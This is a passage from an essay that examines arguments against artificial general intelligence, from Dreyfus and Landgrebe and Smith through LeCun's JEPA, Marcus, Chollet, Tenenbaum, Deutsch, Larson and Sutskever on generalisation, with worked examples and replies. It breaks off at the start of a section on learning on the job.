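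A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to write a rule about safe distances and the regress of rules never starts. The network still follows exact instructions every time it multiplies, but those instructions are about numbers, and Dreyfus was attacking the idea that knowing how to drive consists of instructions about cars. In the introduction to the 1992 edition, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he accepted that neural networks might learn without rules and made a narrower objection. A learner can extend any set of examples in many ways, and a network will extend it as a person would only if it treats the same things as similar. Dreyfus thought this would take human needs, human emotions and a body that can get hurt.

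That is the problem of inductive bias, and training supplies a good deal of what Dreyfus thought only a body could. Text is full of evidence about what people with bodies find similar, important or dangerous, and LLMs learn much of it. His argument holds up better for physical skills, because people write down so little of what they know about them.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, now in its second edition, argue for a limit on every computer program, including programs that learn. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, suggests that it is the book Dreyfus would have written if he had been Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that no central planner could know enough to run an economy. The argument goes roughly like this:

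1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, namely a human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Computers run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. To build a machine with human-level intelligence, engineers need a model of the system that produces such intelligence.
3. The model has to be good enough for them to reproduce the system's behaviour, with any errors too small to matter for the purpose.
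4. No mathematics can model a complex system that well.
5. AGI is therefore impossible.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. Landgrebe and Smith list seven features of complex systems, which can be paraphrased as follows:

- The system evolves, gaining and losing parts.
- Its parts play different roles, and the roles can change.
- Several of the basic forces of physics act in it together.
- It is non-ergodic, so averages are a poor guide to what it will do.
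- A supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later.

Brains, like the weather, are complex in this sense. Landgrebe and Smith call a computer a logic system, meaning that engineers can predict its behaviour from equations and rules. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they conclude that a computer can emulate the mind only in part, as a forecast emulates the weather.

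Their case against learning from data rests on the fourth feature. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at every possible case at once:

$$\frac{X_1 + X_2 + \cdots + X_t}{t} \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The left side is the average of some quantity X over t steps of a single history, and as t grows it approaches the right side, the average of X over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, use a gamble from Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics, to show how the two averages can differ. Each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players rises by 5% a round, but a player who wins half the time loses about 5% a round, because 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9. After 100 rounds, a stake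 of £100 has become about £13,000 on average, because a few players have been extremely lucky, while someone who won exactly half the rounds has 52p.

Training reduces a network's average error, which for n examples is

$$\frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \cdots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Here f is the network, and ℓ measures how far its output for each input x is from the wanted answer y. A low figure guarantees low error on future examples only if they come from the same distribution as past ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep producing new kinds of situations. More data does not help, since all data describe the past. They also point out that a conversation can go in more ways after a few exchanges than there are stars in the galaxy, so no training set can cover them all.

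The gamble shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to model, since both averages take one line of arithmetic. Landgrebe and Smith accept that real complex systems are not so simple, but then non-ergodicity alone cannot be what makes those systems impossible to model. They are right that training does not guarantee that a network will do well on new kinds of example, but it may still do well, depending on how much the new examples have in common with the old ones. People have no guarantee either, since they too can learn only from the past, their own and their ancestors'. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a human brain can respond suitably to such situations without any preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence, but they do not explain why only a brain could have this ability.

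They also predict that machines tested on constantly renewed material will fail on any sequence of text that was absent from their training data. Taken literally, this was already false when they published it in October 2026, because OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a month earlier, was not in anyone's training data. They could fairly answer that mathematics, unlike everyday life, has fixed rules.

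LLMs have not changed Landgrebe and Smith's minds. They class LLMs as partial models of a complex system, which capture mostly correct syntax but not everything a speaker does. The second edition adds material on practical intelligence, an unconscious capability on which, they say, the more intellectual kind depends. This is close to Dreyfus's skilled coping. They maintain that nobody could ever supply training data for practical intelligence, which seems too strong. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), who are also sceptics, describe how a four-legged robot can learn a fast, steady gait using the forces it senses from the ground as training data.

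Step 4 is the most ambitious part of the argument. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, complains that the book sometimes claims that no known mathematics can model complex systems and sometimes that no mathematics ever could. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith have evidence only for the first claim. To establish the second, they would need something like the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Instead, they say that the necessary advance would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists ruled it out. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

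Approximations can also be accurate enough to work, and Simon gives NASA's DART mission as an example. The equations for several bodies pulling on one another have no general exact solution, yet NASA hit an asteroid 160 metres across from seven million miles away. The brain is much harder to model. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) reports that biologists had mapped every connection among the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and still could not model its behaviour.

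### Emulating a brain and matching its abilities

The worm would be a serious obstacle if modelling a brain were the only way to build AGI, as Step 2 assumes. But two programs can alphabetize the same list of names by different methods. Rapaport says that one system simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and emulates it if it also uses the same method. He thinks AGI needs only simulation, and not of any particular person. Human abilities vary, so a machine only has to perform somewhere within the human range.

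Landgrebe and Smith answered that they had never demanded a perfect emulation. They argued that nobody can model a complex system well enough, even a parrot that solves a new foraging problem without trial and error. They still assume that engineers must model whatever has the ability they want. Deep learning is a counterexample, because networks learned to recognise faces from labelled photographs although nobody can write down how people do it. Landgrebe and Smith regard a trained network as a huge implicit model, and they do not believe that optimisation will ever find one good enough for general intelligence. They may be right, but this is a prediction about what training can achieve, and the mathematics of complex systems does not settle it.

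Simon (2023), *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, makes the same objection by distinguishing between copying one particular thing and making another of its kind. Forecasters cannot say far in advance exactly where a particular hurricane will make landfall, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, a program might fail to predict what you will decide tomorrow and still be as intelligent as you are. Simon also compares AGI to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler that could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer but that people still used to make music. Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of AGI, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, fits this reading, because a machine would qualify if it could cope with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do.

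Simon doubts that people cope with complex systems well enough to support the argument. Nobody knows whether it will rain at three o'clock a month from now, so a traveller packs both an umbrella and suntan lotion. If preparing for both outcomes counts as coping, a machine could cope with rough models too. If coping means having the control that an accurate model would give, people don't cope either. Landgrebe and Smith accepted that this version of the argument was flawed but said it was Simon's, not theirs, although he traces it to a paper they wrote in 2021. They see the mistake as thinking of the brain as a computer at all.

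He also suggested that programs can themselves be complex systems. In the Game of Life, cells in a grid switch on and off by a simple rule, and often the only way to find out what will happen is to run it. Training a neural network also has several of the seven features. Landgrebe and Smith replied that a program's output may resemble that of a complex system to some extent without the program being one. Their reply is fair as a claim about what the program is, but AGI depends on how closely a program's output can resemble that of a complex system.

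### Simulating the physics

Even if copying a brain were the only route to artificial general intelligence, a computer might be able to do it. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, a claim now known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. He had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary one does not meet the strict version of the principle for quantum systems. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could in principle simulate a brain, and the simulation would do whatever the brain does.

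Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that the principle is a conjecture, and that physics has only very incomplete models of nature. They add that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure that, and perhaps nobody ever will. But they do not claim that a complex system would be uncomputable if someone knew its equations and starting state. So they use "impossible" to mean that nobody will ever obtain the model. That is a claim about measurement and human knowledge, and it leaves open what a computer could do with the right program.

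They also object that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history and could not predict an open environment. Real brains cannot predict such an environment either, and a machine that did everything one person's brain does would be as intelligent as that person.

A program that reasons probably would not need to model all 10²⁶ particles in the brain. The brain does much besides thinking, and Astral Codex Ten notes that nobody knows how many of its processes intelligence requires. Rapaport asked what turbulence, one of Landgrebe and Smith's favourite examples of a complex process, has to do with cognition. They answered that the blood vessels supplying the neurons are full of turbulence. The brain needs blood and oxygen to think, but a program may be able to reason without simulating either.

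### New uses for a screwdriver

Computer scientist Andrea Roli and biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman have a different reason for thinking that programs fall short. Living things constantly make and repair themselves, and they die if they stop. Some things are therefore good or bad for them, and even a bacterium has goals of its own in this minimal sense. How an object can be used depends on the goals and abilities of whoever is using it. Psychologists call each possible use an affordance.

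Kauffman and Roli (2023) argue in *A third transition in science?* that nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver in advance. It can turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door and scrape putty off a window. Tied to a stick, it can spear fish, and its owner could rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. In 1690 nobody could have used one to short-circuit an electrical connection. The uses have no natural order, and in general you cannot deduce one from another. For example, you cannot work out that a screwdriver can spear a fish from knowing that it can wedge a door.

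Roli and colleagues argue that no program running on an ordinary computer can be fully general. They reason that a program works with objects, properties and operations that its designers have fixed, explicitly or by implication. It can combine these in new ways but cannot go beyond them, whereas organisms keep finding uses for things that nobody had listed in advance.

They do not think a body would help. By their reasoning, a robot that had to open a tin of paint with only a screwdriver might discover, by moving about at random, that the screwdriver is thin and hard. But it could not tell that this discovery was progress and that pushing the tin to the left was not. If the solution took several such steps, the robot would complete them only by luck.

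Kauffman and Roli go further and argue that no mathematics built on set theory can describe how new uses of a screwdriver arise. In set theory, two sets are identical if they have the same members. Nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver, so, they argue, those uses do not form a proper set. They call this a "conceptual demonstration" rather than a mathematical proof.

The fact that nobody can list every use of a screwdriver is not convincing evidence that a program cannot find new ones. Mathematicians work with many sets whose members nobody can list, such as the real numbers. The word "use" is vaguer than "real number", but a program can open a tin without a definition of "use" or a complete list of uses. Nobody can list every English sentence either, yet a finite vocabulary and grammar can produce new ones. Similarly, a program that represents a screwdriver's shape, stiffness and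 strength could work out that the screwdriver will lever off a lid, even if no programmer entered levering as a use.

Roli and colleagues would say that levering was already implicit in the program's starting assumptions. But if everything a program discovers counts as implicit, no discovery could be evidence against their argument. By that standard, one could also call every human invention implicit in the inventor's brain and the laws of physics.

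Roli and colleagues anticipated the objection that deep learning networks find patterns nobody told them to look for. They answer that the designers still choose the variables and the measure of success. That is true, but the choice can leave a lot open. A network trained to predict text improves by learning about screwdrivers, paint, fishing and anything else people write about. They also say that a program's outputs depend entirely on its inputs and never on the history of its own organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replied that an LLM's weights are such a history. Roli and colleagues could reply that an organism makes its own history while a developer imposes one on a network, but it is unclear why that difference should affect what either can do with a screwdriver.

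Their conclusion is also narrower than Landgrebe and Smith's. They allow that engineers might get past the limit by building robots or computers out of living cells.

### Deciding what is relevant

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that the ability to pick out what matters, which they call "relevance realization", cannot be an algorithm. Anyone solving a problem needs this ability before they can start. A person with a stuck lid on a paint tin might attend to the rim, the colour of the screwdriver's handle, the price of the paint or the noise of the traffic. A program can search for the best solution only within some set of options. Choosing that set is a further problem, which needs its own set of options, and so on without end. Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms can pick out what matters because they have something to lose, while algorithms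 exist only in a "small world" in which a programmer has already made the problem definite.

This argument is related to Dreyfus's regress of rules, and Roli and colleagues credit him with identifying the difficulty. Jaeger still held this view in July 2026, when he discussed the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between living things and AI on the Brain Inspired podcast, in *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026).

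The regress is a good argument against calculating relevance from nothing, but neither people nor neural networks do that. Babies are born with a tendency to look at faces and moving things, and they learn from there. A trained network responds strongly to some features of its input and hardly at all to others, without first searching for the relevant ones. Jaeger and colleagues say that the programmer still supplied the frame, even if only indirectly, but evolution supplied the baby's frame.

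They would answer that the baby's goals are still its own, because it has to stay alive. This matters if AGI has to choose its own goals, as Roli and colleagues require, but it matters less for most of the definitions that companies use. Much paid work involves taking on someone else's goal, as when a decorator's assistant opens a tin because the decorator asked.

Some researchers are looking for the beginnings of self-maintenance inside programs. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, from 2025, is about Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life. Lenia's rules govern only interactions between neighbouring cells, and the researchers search for patterns that hold themselves together, move and withstand disturbance. Such a pattern does not make its own parts as a living cell does, so it would not satisfy Jaeger, but it does make the boundary between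 organisms and programs look less absolute.

### The Chinese Room and the question of performance

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes and passes out the characters that the rules tell him to. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he still does not understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, since the man does everything a computer would do. A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese.

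Whoever is right about that, the argument puts no limit on performance, because Searle stipulated that the answers were perfect. If he is right, a machine could do every job in the world without understanding anything. He also did not think that machines in general are incapable of thought, and Rapaport quotes him as saying that human bodies and brains are machines. It is still an open question whether LLMs' success shows that they are intelligent. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) describes people who accept that LLMs have passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, but deny that LLMs are intelligent.

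The biological arguments have the same difficulty. Roli and colleagues admit that it may be impossible to tell real agency from a sophisticated imitation by observation, and they call this objection "quite serious". They answer that their theory explains more about organisms, including how they maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason for biologists to adopt the theory, but it does not identify a task at which the imitation would fail. Jaeger and colleagues allow that an algorithm can superficially mimic relevance realization, and say only that it can never capture the whole process. They do not show that the part it misses is necessary for any kind of work.

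Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an agent. *Varieties of agency* (Gangopadhyay, Knappik and Puusepp, 2025) summarises a paper by the philosopher Wong, who separates definitions based on how a system is organised from definitions based on how it behaves. Wong thinks both are necessary and warns against assumptions that exclude AI from the start. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* (2018) similarly criticises theories that equate mind with life for ruling out artificial minds simply because they lack the right biology.

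Landgrebe and Smith run a greater risk of being refuted by a machine that performs well, because they name things they say no machine will ever do. Their examples include looking after young children in a playground and answering a heckler with a witty retort.

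## Abilities that current deep learning is said to lack

Many critics of deep learning believe that a computer could have human-level intelligence, but that today's networks lack an ability that further scaling will not provide. They disagree about which ability is missing, and most have proposed a way to supply it.

### LeCun on what text leaves out

LeCun thinks that text contains too little about the physical world. A child who has knocked enough cups off tables can predict what will happen to the next one, but people write down very little of such knowledge. At a talk in Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

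He supports this with a calculation. Developers train a large LLM on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about three bytes per token, that comes to 60 to 90 terabytes (TB), or roughly 100 TB. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes (MB) a second, one byte for each of their two million fibres:

$$16{,}000 \text{ hours} \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds per hour} \times 2 \text{ MB per second} \approx 115 \text{ TB}$$

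A four-year-old has seen about as much data as an LLM has read, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that much text.

The rate at which the eyes send data to the brain is uncertain. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun used 20 MB a second, which meant the child had taken in about 50 times as much data as the LLMs of the time. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him using 1 MB a second. Lower figures like this have better support, since neuroscientists at the University of Pennsylvania estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends about 10 million bits, or 1.25 MB, a second.

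Even if the totals are equal, equal bytes do not mean equal information. Most of what the eye sends repeats what it sent a moment earlier. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes, as many bytes as some 10,000 novels, and learns almost nothing. Text is repetitive too, and a good language model can compress English to around a tenth of its size. The two can't be compared neutrally, because the value of a byte depends on what the learner needs to know. A child can't learn how far away the sun is by looking at the sky, or how to catch a ball by reading. Children born blind miss the entire 115 TB and still grow up with normal intelligence, so the number of bytes passing through the eyes evidently doesn't matter. LeCun can still say that experience of the world matters, because these children have touch and hearing.

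LeCun's calculation is a fair argument against training on text alone. But developers have been adding pictures, sound and video to their training data for years, so he also needs to argue that the usual methods will not work on video.

### JEPA and AMI Labs

According to The Decoder, LeCun says that researchers have tried for 20 years to make networks learn from video as they do from text, by predicting the next frame pixel by pixel. He says they have failed because the possible next events are practically infinite. In a film of a windy field, for example, no network can predict where each blade of grass will be. Training penalises every wrong prediction, so the network uses much of its capacity on detail that nobody needs. Litman (2026) explains in *The Annotated JEPA* that LLMs mostly avoid this problem because language is already a compressed description, in which people leave out such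 detail.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of what is missing and not the thing itself. LeCun and his colleagues at Meta built a version for video, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe. In outline, it learns like this:

1. The computer hides patches of a video clip *y*, leaving a partial clip *x*.
2. A network called the encoder, *E*, turns *x* into a representation, which is a long list of numbers.
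3. Another network, the predictor *P*, uses those numbers to guess the representation of the hidden patches.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the guess and the representation of the same patches in the full clip:

$$\lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. Training also shapes the representation, so the encoder can learn to keep the path of a ball and leave out the grass.

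The encoder can also learn to drop everything. If it gave the same numbers for every clip, the predictor would always be right but the model would be useless. V-JEPA 2 avoids this failure, called collapse, by calculating the target with *Ē*, a slowly changing average of earlier versions of the encoder, which training does not adjust directly. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, uses a simpler method, penalising the encoder unless its representations spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

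Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then used 62 hours of robot-arm video to train a predictor of the effects of the arm's movements. Given a photograph of the goal, the system predicts the results of many sequences of movements and picks the sequence whose result is closest to the photograph. The arm makes the first movement, and the system plans again. The researchers tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, and a box 65% of the time. Octo, a system that imitates recorded movements, succeeded 15% and 10% of the time. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each movement, while a world model that generated video took four minutes.

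These were good results for so little robot data, but the researchers had to supply photographs of the intermediate steps and try different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Errors also built up when the model predicted far ahead. A million hours of video is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, so a shortage of video can hardly explain these problems. LeCun's later work suggests another explanation. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out that a system that only watches has trouble telling causes from coincidences, and that children also learn by acting.

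Progress in 2026 has been quick on small problems. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained a JEPA to predict and choose actions at the same time. It averaged 93.5% success on ten simulated tasks, such as hanging up a tool, against 50.9% for LeWorldModel. Long plans are still hard, even in simulation. When the researchers moved the goal to 100 steps away, average success on four of the tasks was 46.2%, against 10.9% for LeWorldModel. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that representations become useful for choosing actions through learning by prediction, not by reconstructing the image, which supports LeCun's design. However, several of the robot systems that Fu and colleagues list as alternatives are built on video generators, and nobody has shown that such generators have reached a limit.

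LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and his company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The same article says that preprints from his circle in May 2026 showed current models to be brittle. AMI's progress is hard to judge. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) repeats the headline of a September TechCrunch article on the industry's secrecy. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese overview of the field, reports the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's view that "world model" has come to stand for whatever existing AI lacks, and that nobody knows what such a model would have to contain to generalise as a child does.

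JEPA would not be a large paradigm change in any case. V-JEPA 2 consists of transformers that learn by the usual small adjustments to their weights, and it improved with more video, a bigger network and longer training.

### Marcus on variables and rules

Marcus's criticism applies to JEPA as much as to LLMs. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that much of human thought uses variables, as algebra does. Someone who understands "*x* plus zero is *x*" can apply it to any number, including one they have never seen. Marcus argued that the neural networks of the time could not learn such rules in general form, because they learned only about the inputs in their training data.

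Marcus's standard example was copying. Suppose a network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers, and every number in the training set is even and so ends in 0. A person who then sees 1111 will copy it as 1111, but the network outputs 1110 because the weights leading to its last output were only trained to produce 0. It has learned a separate mapping for each digit instead of a general rule for copying. Babies seem better at learning general rules. In 1999 Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of syllables with a pattern such as "ga ti ga". The babies then reacted differently to new syllables depending on whether they followed that pattern ("wo fe wo") or another ("wo fe fe").

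Marcus wants a hybrid in which a network handles perception and explicit symbols handle rules, facts about individuals, and reasoning. The best reply is that a modern architecture can learn something close to a variable. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it does not have to learn copying separately for each one. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described parts of transformers, called induction heads, that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever came after it. They do this even with random sequences that were not in the training text. LLMs can also write a program that uses variables and have a computer run it, which gives them exact rules.

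Marcus can fairly argue that running a program is symbol manipulation, which supports his view. He also stresses the word "reliably", since a network that usually follows a rule differs from a program that always does. But people also break rules they know well, such as those of arithmetic. AGI needs to be as reliable as a competent person, and tests can show whether networks are that reliable on unfamiliar problems.

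### Chollet on acquiring new skills

Chollet's concern that developers can buy skill with enough training data led him to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, is long, but its core is roughly

$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \text{average over tasks of}\;\; \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

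By this measure, a player who reaches a given standard at a new game after ten games is far more intelligent than one who needs ten million. Built-in knowledge also counts against a system, so a chess program gets little credit for knowing the openings if its author wrote them all in.

Chollet thinks deep learning scores poorly because it fits a smooth curve through its examples. Such a curve predicts points between known ones well, so a network that has seen many photographs of cats can recognise another cat. But many skills depend on exact steps, and being close to a known example doesn't help with those. For example, 7,919 and 7,921 are almost the same size, but the first is prime and the second is 89 × 89.

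Chollet's remedy is program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains a few examples. Given that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3] and [9, 4] becomes [4, 9], it should find "sort the list", which works for lists of any length. The search can be enormous, because 50 basic operations allow about 10¹⁷ possible ten-step programs. He therefore wants to use a neural network to narrow the search to promising programs, much as AlphaGo's network narrowed its search to promising moves. He and Knoop started a company, Ndea, in 2025 to work on this.

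LLMs may have started doing this already. A reasoning model tries one approach, detects that it has failed and tries another. Chollet suggested in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3 worked by searching through programs written in ordinary language, which he considered a real break from earlier LLMs. He was guessing at how o3 worked, but if he was right, further training of a language model produced the ability he had said was missing. GPT-6 Astra's results on his foundation's puzzle games also suggest that LLMs can gain this ability. Chollet can still object that the denominator of his formula should include everything in Astra's training. By that measure, no LLM will look intelligent for a long time, however quickly it learns a new game.

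### Tenenbaum on building models from little data

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, also wants AI to think with programs, but probabilistic ones. His *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026) argues that intelligence begins with a capacity to model the world, which brains have before they have language or much experience. A mouse has a brain about a thousand times smaller than a human's and learns nothing from text, yet it finds its way around new places and is hard to trap. In his view, scaling starts with simple pattern-learning in the hope that world models will emerge. He thinks this explains why LLMs have been so uneven. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on a hard American contest for high-school students but scored under 75% on one for third and fourth graders.

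His alternative treats reasoning as Bayesian inference, which means revising the probability of each possible explanation as evidence comes in. One of his group's tests concerns canoe races. To take made-up numbers, suppose half of all rowers are strong, and that a team wins 80% of its races if Sam is strong and 40% if he is weak. After one win,

$$P(\text{Sam is strong} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 67\%$$

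Now someone mentions that Sam had just taken an energy drink, which gave his team an 85% chance of winning if he is strong and a 70% chance if he is weak. The win is now weaker evidence of Sam's strength, and the probability that he is strong falls to about 55%. People make this kind of adjustment without effort, even when nobody has told them to consider energy drinks.

Tenenbaum's group has built a prototype that does it too. An LLM translates the story into code, supplies general knowledge that might be relevant, such as how effort affects results, and writes a small program for that situation only. Other software then calculates the probabilities. The researchers asked people to invent new complications, such as a stomach virus or a bad night's sleep, and the prototype's judgements were closer to human judgements than those of an LLM alone. In related work, a small LLM turned descriptions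 of stacked blocks into simulations, which predicted quite well whether people expected more red or more yellow blocks to fall when someone bumped the table.

Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary. It covers a few narrow kinds of question, and in each field where the group's models predict people very accurately, researchers wrote at least part of the code. The prototype also relies on the LLM for what looks like the hardest part, which is coming up with the stomach virus's effect on rowing and identifying it as relevant. Any LLM that can write code can write a probabilistic program, so Tenenbaum's method could become another tool for LLMs. He thinks that would be the wrong way round, because language should be a tool of the reasoning system. An LLM that used his method as a tool might well be less efficient than the system he wants, but it is not obvious that it would be less capable. He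 is also not very hostile to scaling, which he calls "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars".

### Deutsch and Larson on new explanations

Deutsch's 2012 essay is about where new explanations come from, whereas Bayesian inference chooses among explanations that somebody has already thought of. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising their guesses, not by generalising from observations. For decades, Deutsch had seen only years that began with "19", and a creature that simply extended the pattern would have expected the year after 1999 to begin with "19" too. Deutsch fully expected "20" because he understood how people number years.

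Deutsch thinks AI researchers are trying to build something they cannot yet describe. He is convinced that the universality of computation means a program could create explanations. But he argues that writing one will first require a philosophical theory of how explanations are created. Better performance on tests cannot replace that theory, in his view, because no list of required outputs can specify creativity.

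Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, makes a similar argument in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) about abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for reasoning from a surprising fact to whatever would best explain it. If the street is wet, it has probably rained, but if only one side is wet and there is a fire engine at the corner, someone has probably opened a hydrant. Larson says that symbolic AI automated deduction and machine learning automated induction, but that abduction can't be reduced to either and nobody has any idea how to program it. He accepts that induction is a real way of learning, whereas Deutsch, like Popper, thinks it is a myth.

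Both arguments assume that people must understand an ability before they can build it. But natural selection produced the human ability to explain things without understanding it, and training has given networks abilities that no programmer could have written down. Larson's version also confuses how a system learns with how it reasons afterwards. An LLM learns by a kind of induction over text, yet it will readily suggest the hydrant. The text is full of doctors, detectives and mechanics reasoning abductively, and training a network to predict what they will say next rewards it for being able to reason the same way.

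A defender of Larson could answer that the hydrant is in thousands of books, and that the real test is whether a machine can produce an explanation nobody has had before. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is some evidence that one can, because it was not in any book. Deutsch could fairly reply that the problem had already been posed and a computer could check the answer, while Darwin had neither advantage. But Deutsch's theory gives no way of telling from the outside whether a system creates explanations, so it is hard to say what a machine would have to do to prove him wrong.

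### Learning from fewer examples

Chollet and Tenenbaum criticize deep learning for needing too much data, and other critics treat this objection as decisive by itself. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on Wellesley College's computer science site, calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear 105 million words by the age of four, and calls even that a ludicrous overestimate. LLMs train on well over 100,000 times that many words.

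This does not fit well with LeCun's calculation, in which the child and the LLM get about the same amount of data. A child needs very few words, but takes in a lot of data if visual input is counted. What each one learns also matters, since an LLM's trillions of words teach it law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages, which a four-year-old doesn't learn.

Ilya Sutskever has made the most influential version of the complaint, partly because he did so much to bring about the age of scaling. He helped build the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist, and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research,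 "just with big computers". He said that making everything 100 times larger would make a difference but would not transform everything. He was most bothered that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He suspects that companies, without quite meaning to, design training tasks to resemble the tests on which they want good scores. That would explain how a model could do brilliantly on a programming test but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, and then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

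The usual reply is that evolution gives people a huge advantage. Vision and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so a teenager who learns to drive in ten hours is adding only a little to abilities they already have. Sutskever accepts this for driving but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for people to have evolved for them. He concludes that people must have a better way of learning. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because mathematics draws on older abilities such as language, planning and a sense of space, and it suits human minds because people invented it.

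Sutskever suggested that part of the answer might be a better value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows at once that something went wrong. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model gets no such signal until it has finished, which may take many thousands of steps. But Sutskever expects a value function only to speed up learning. He said that human beings prove the deeper problem has a solution, and that he had ideas about it but could not discuss them.

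Sutskever had a business reason to favour ideas over scale. SSI had raised $3 billion, and Patel pointed out that OpenAI was spending more than that each year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that small experiments can be enough to establish a new idea, and that the inventors of the transformer never used more than 64 chips in an experiment. SSI has since sought bigger computers too, and got access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

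AI's later successes in mathematics do not settle whether he was right. They show that the existing companies were far from stalling, but the diligent student would also do well in mathematics, because it is where a model can practise most and check its own answers. The better evidence against him is that, since GPT-3 in 2020, LLMs have been able to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. A model can need trillions of words of training to become a fast learner, but how fast it learns afterwards matters more to an employer with a new task.

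### Learning on the job

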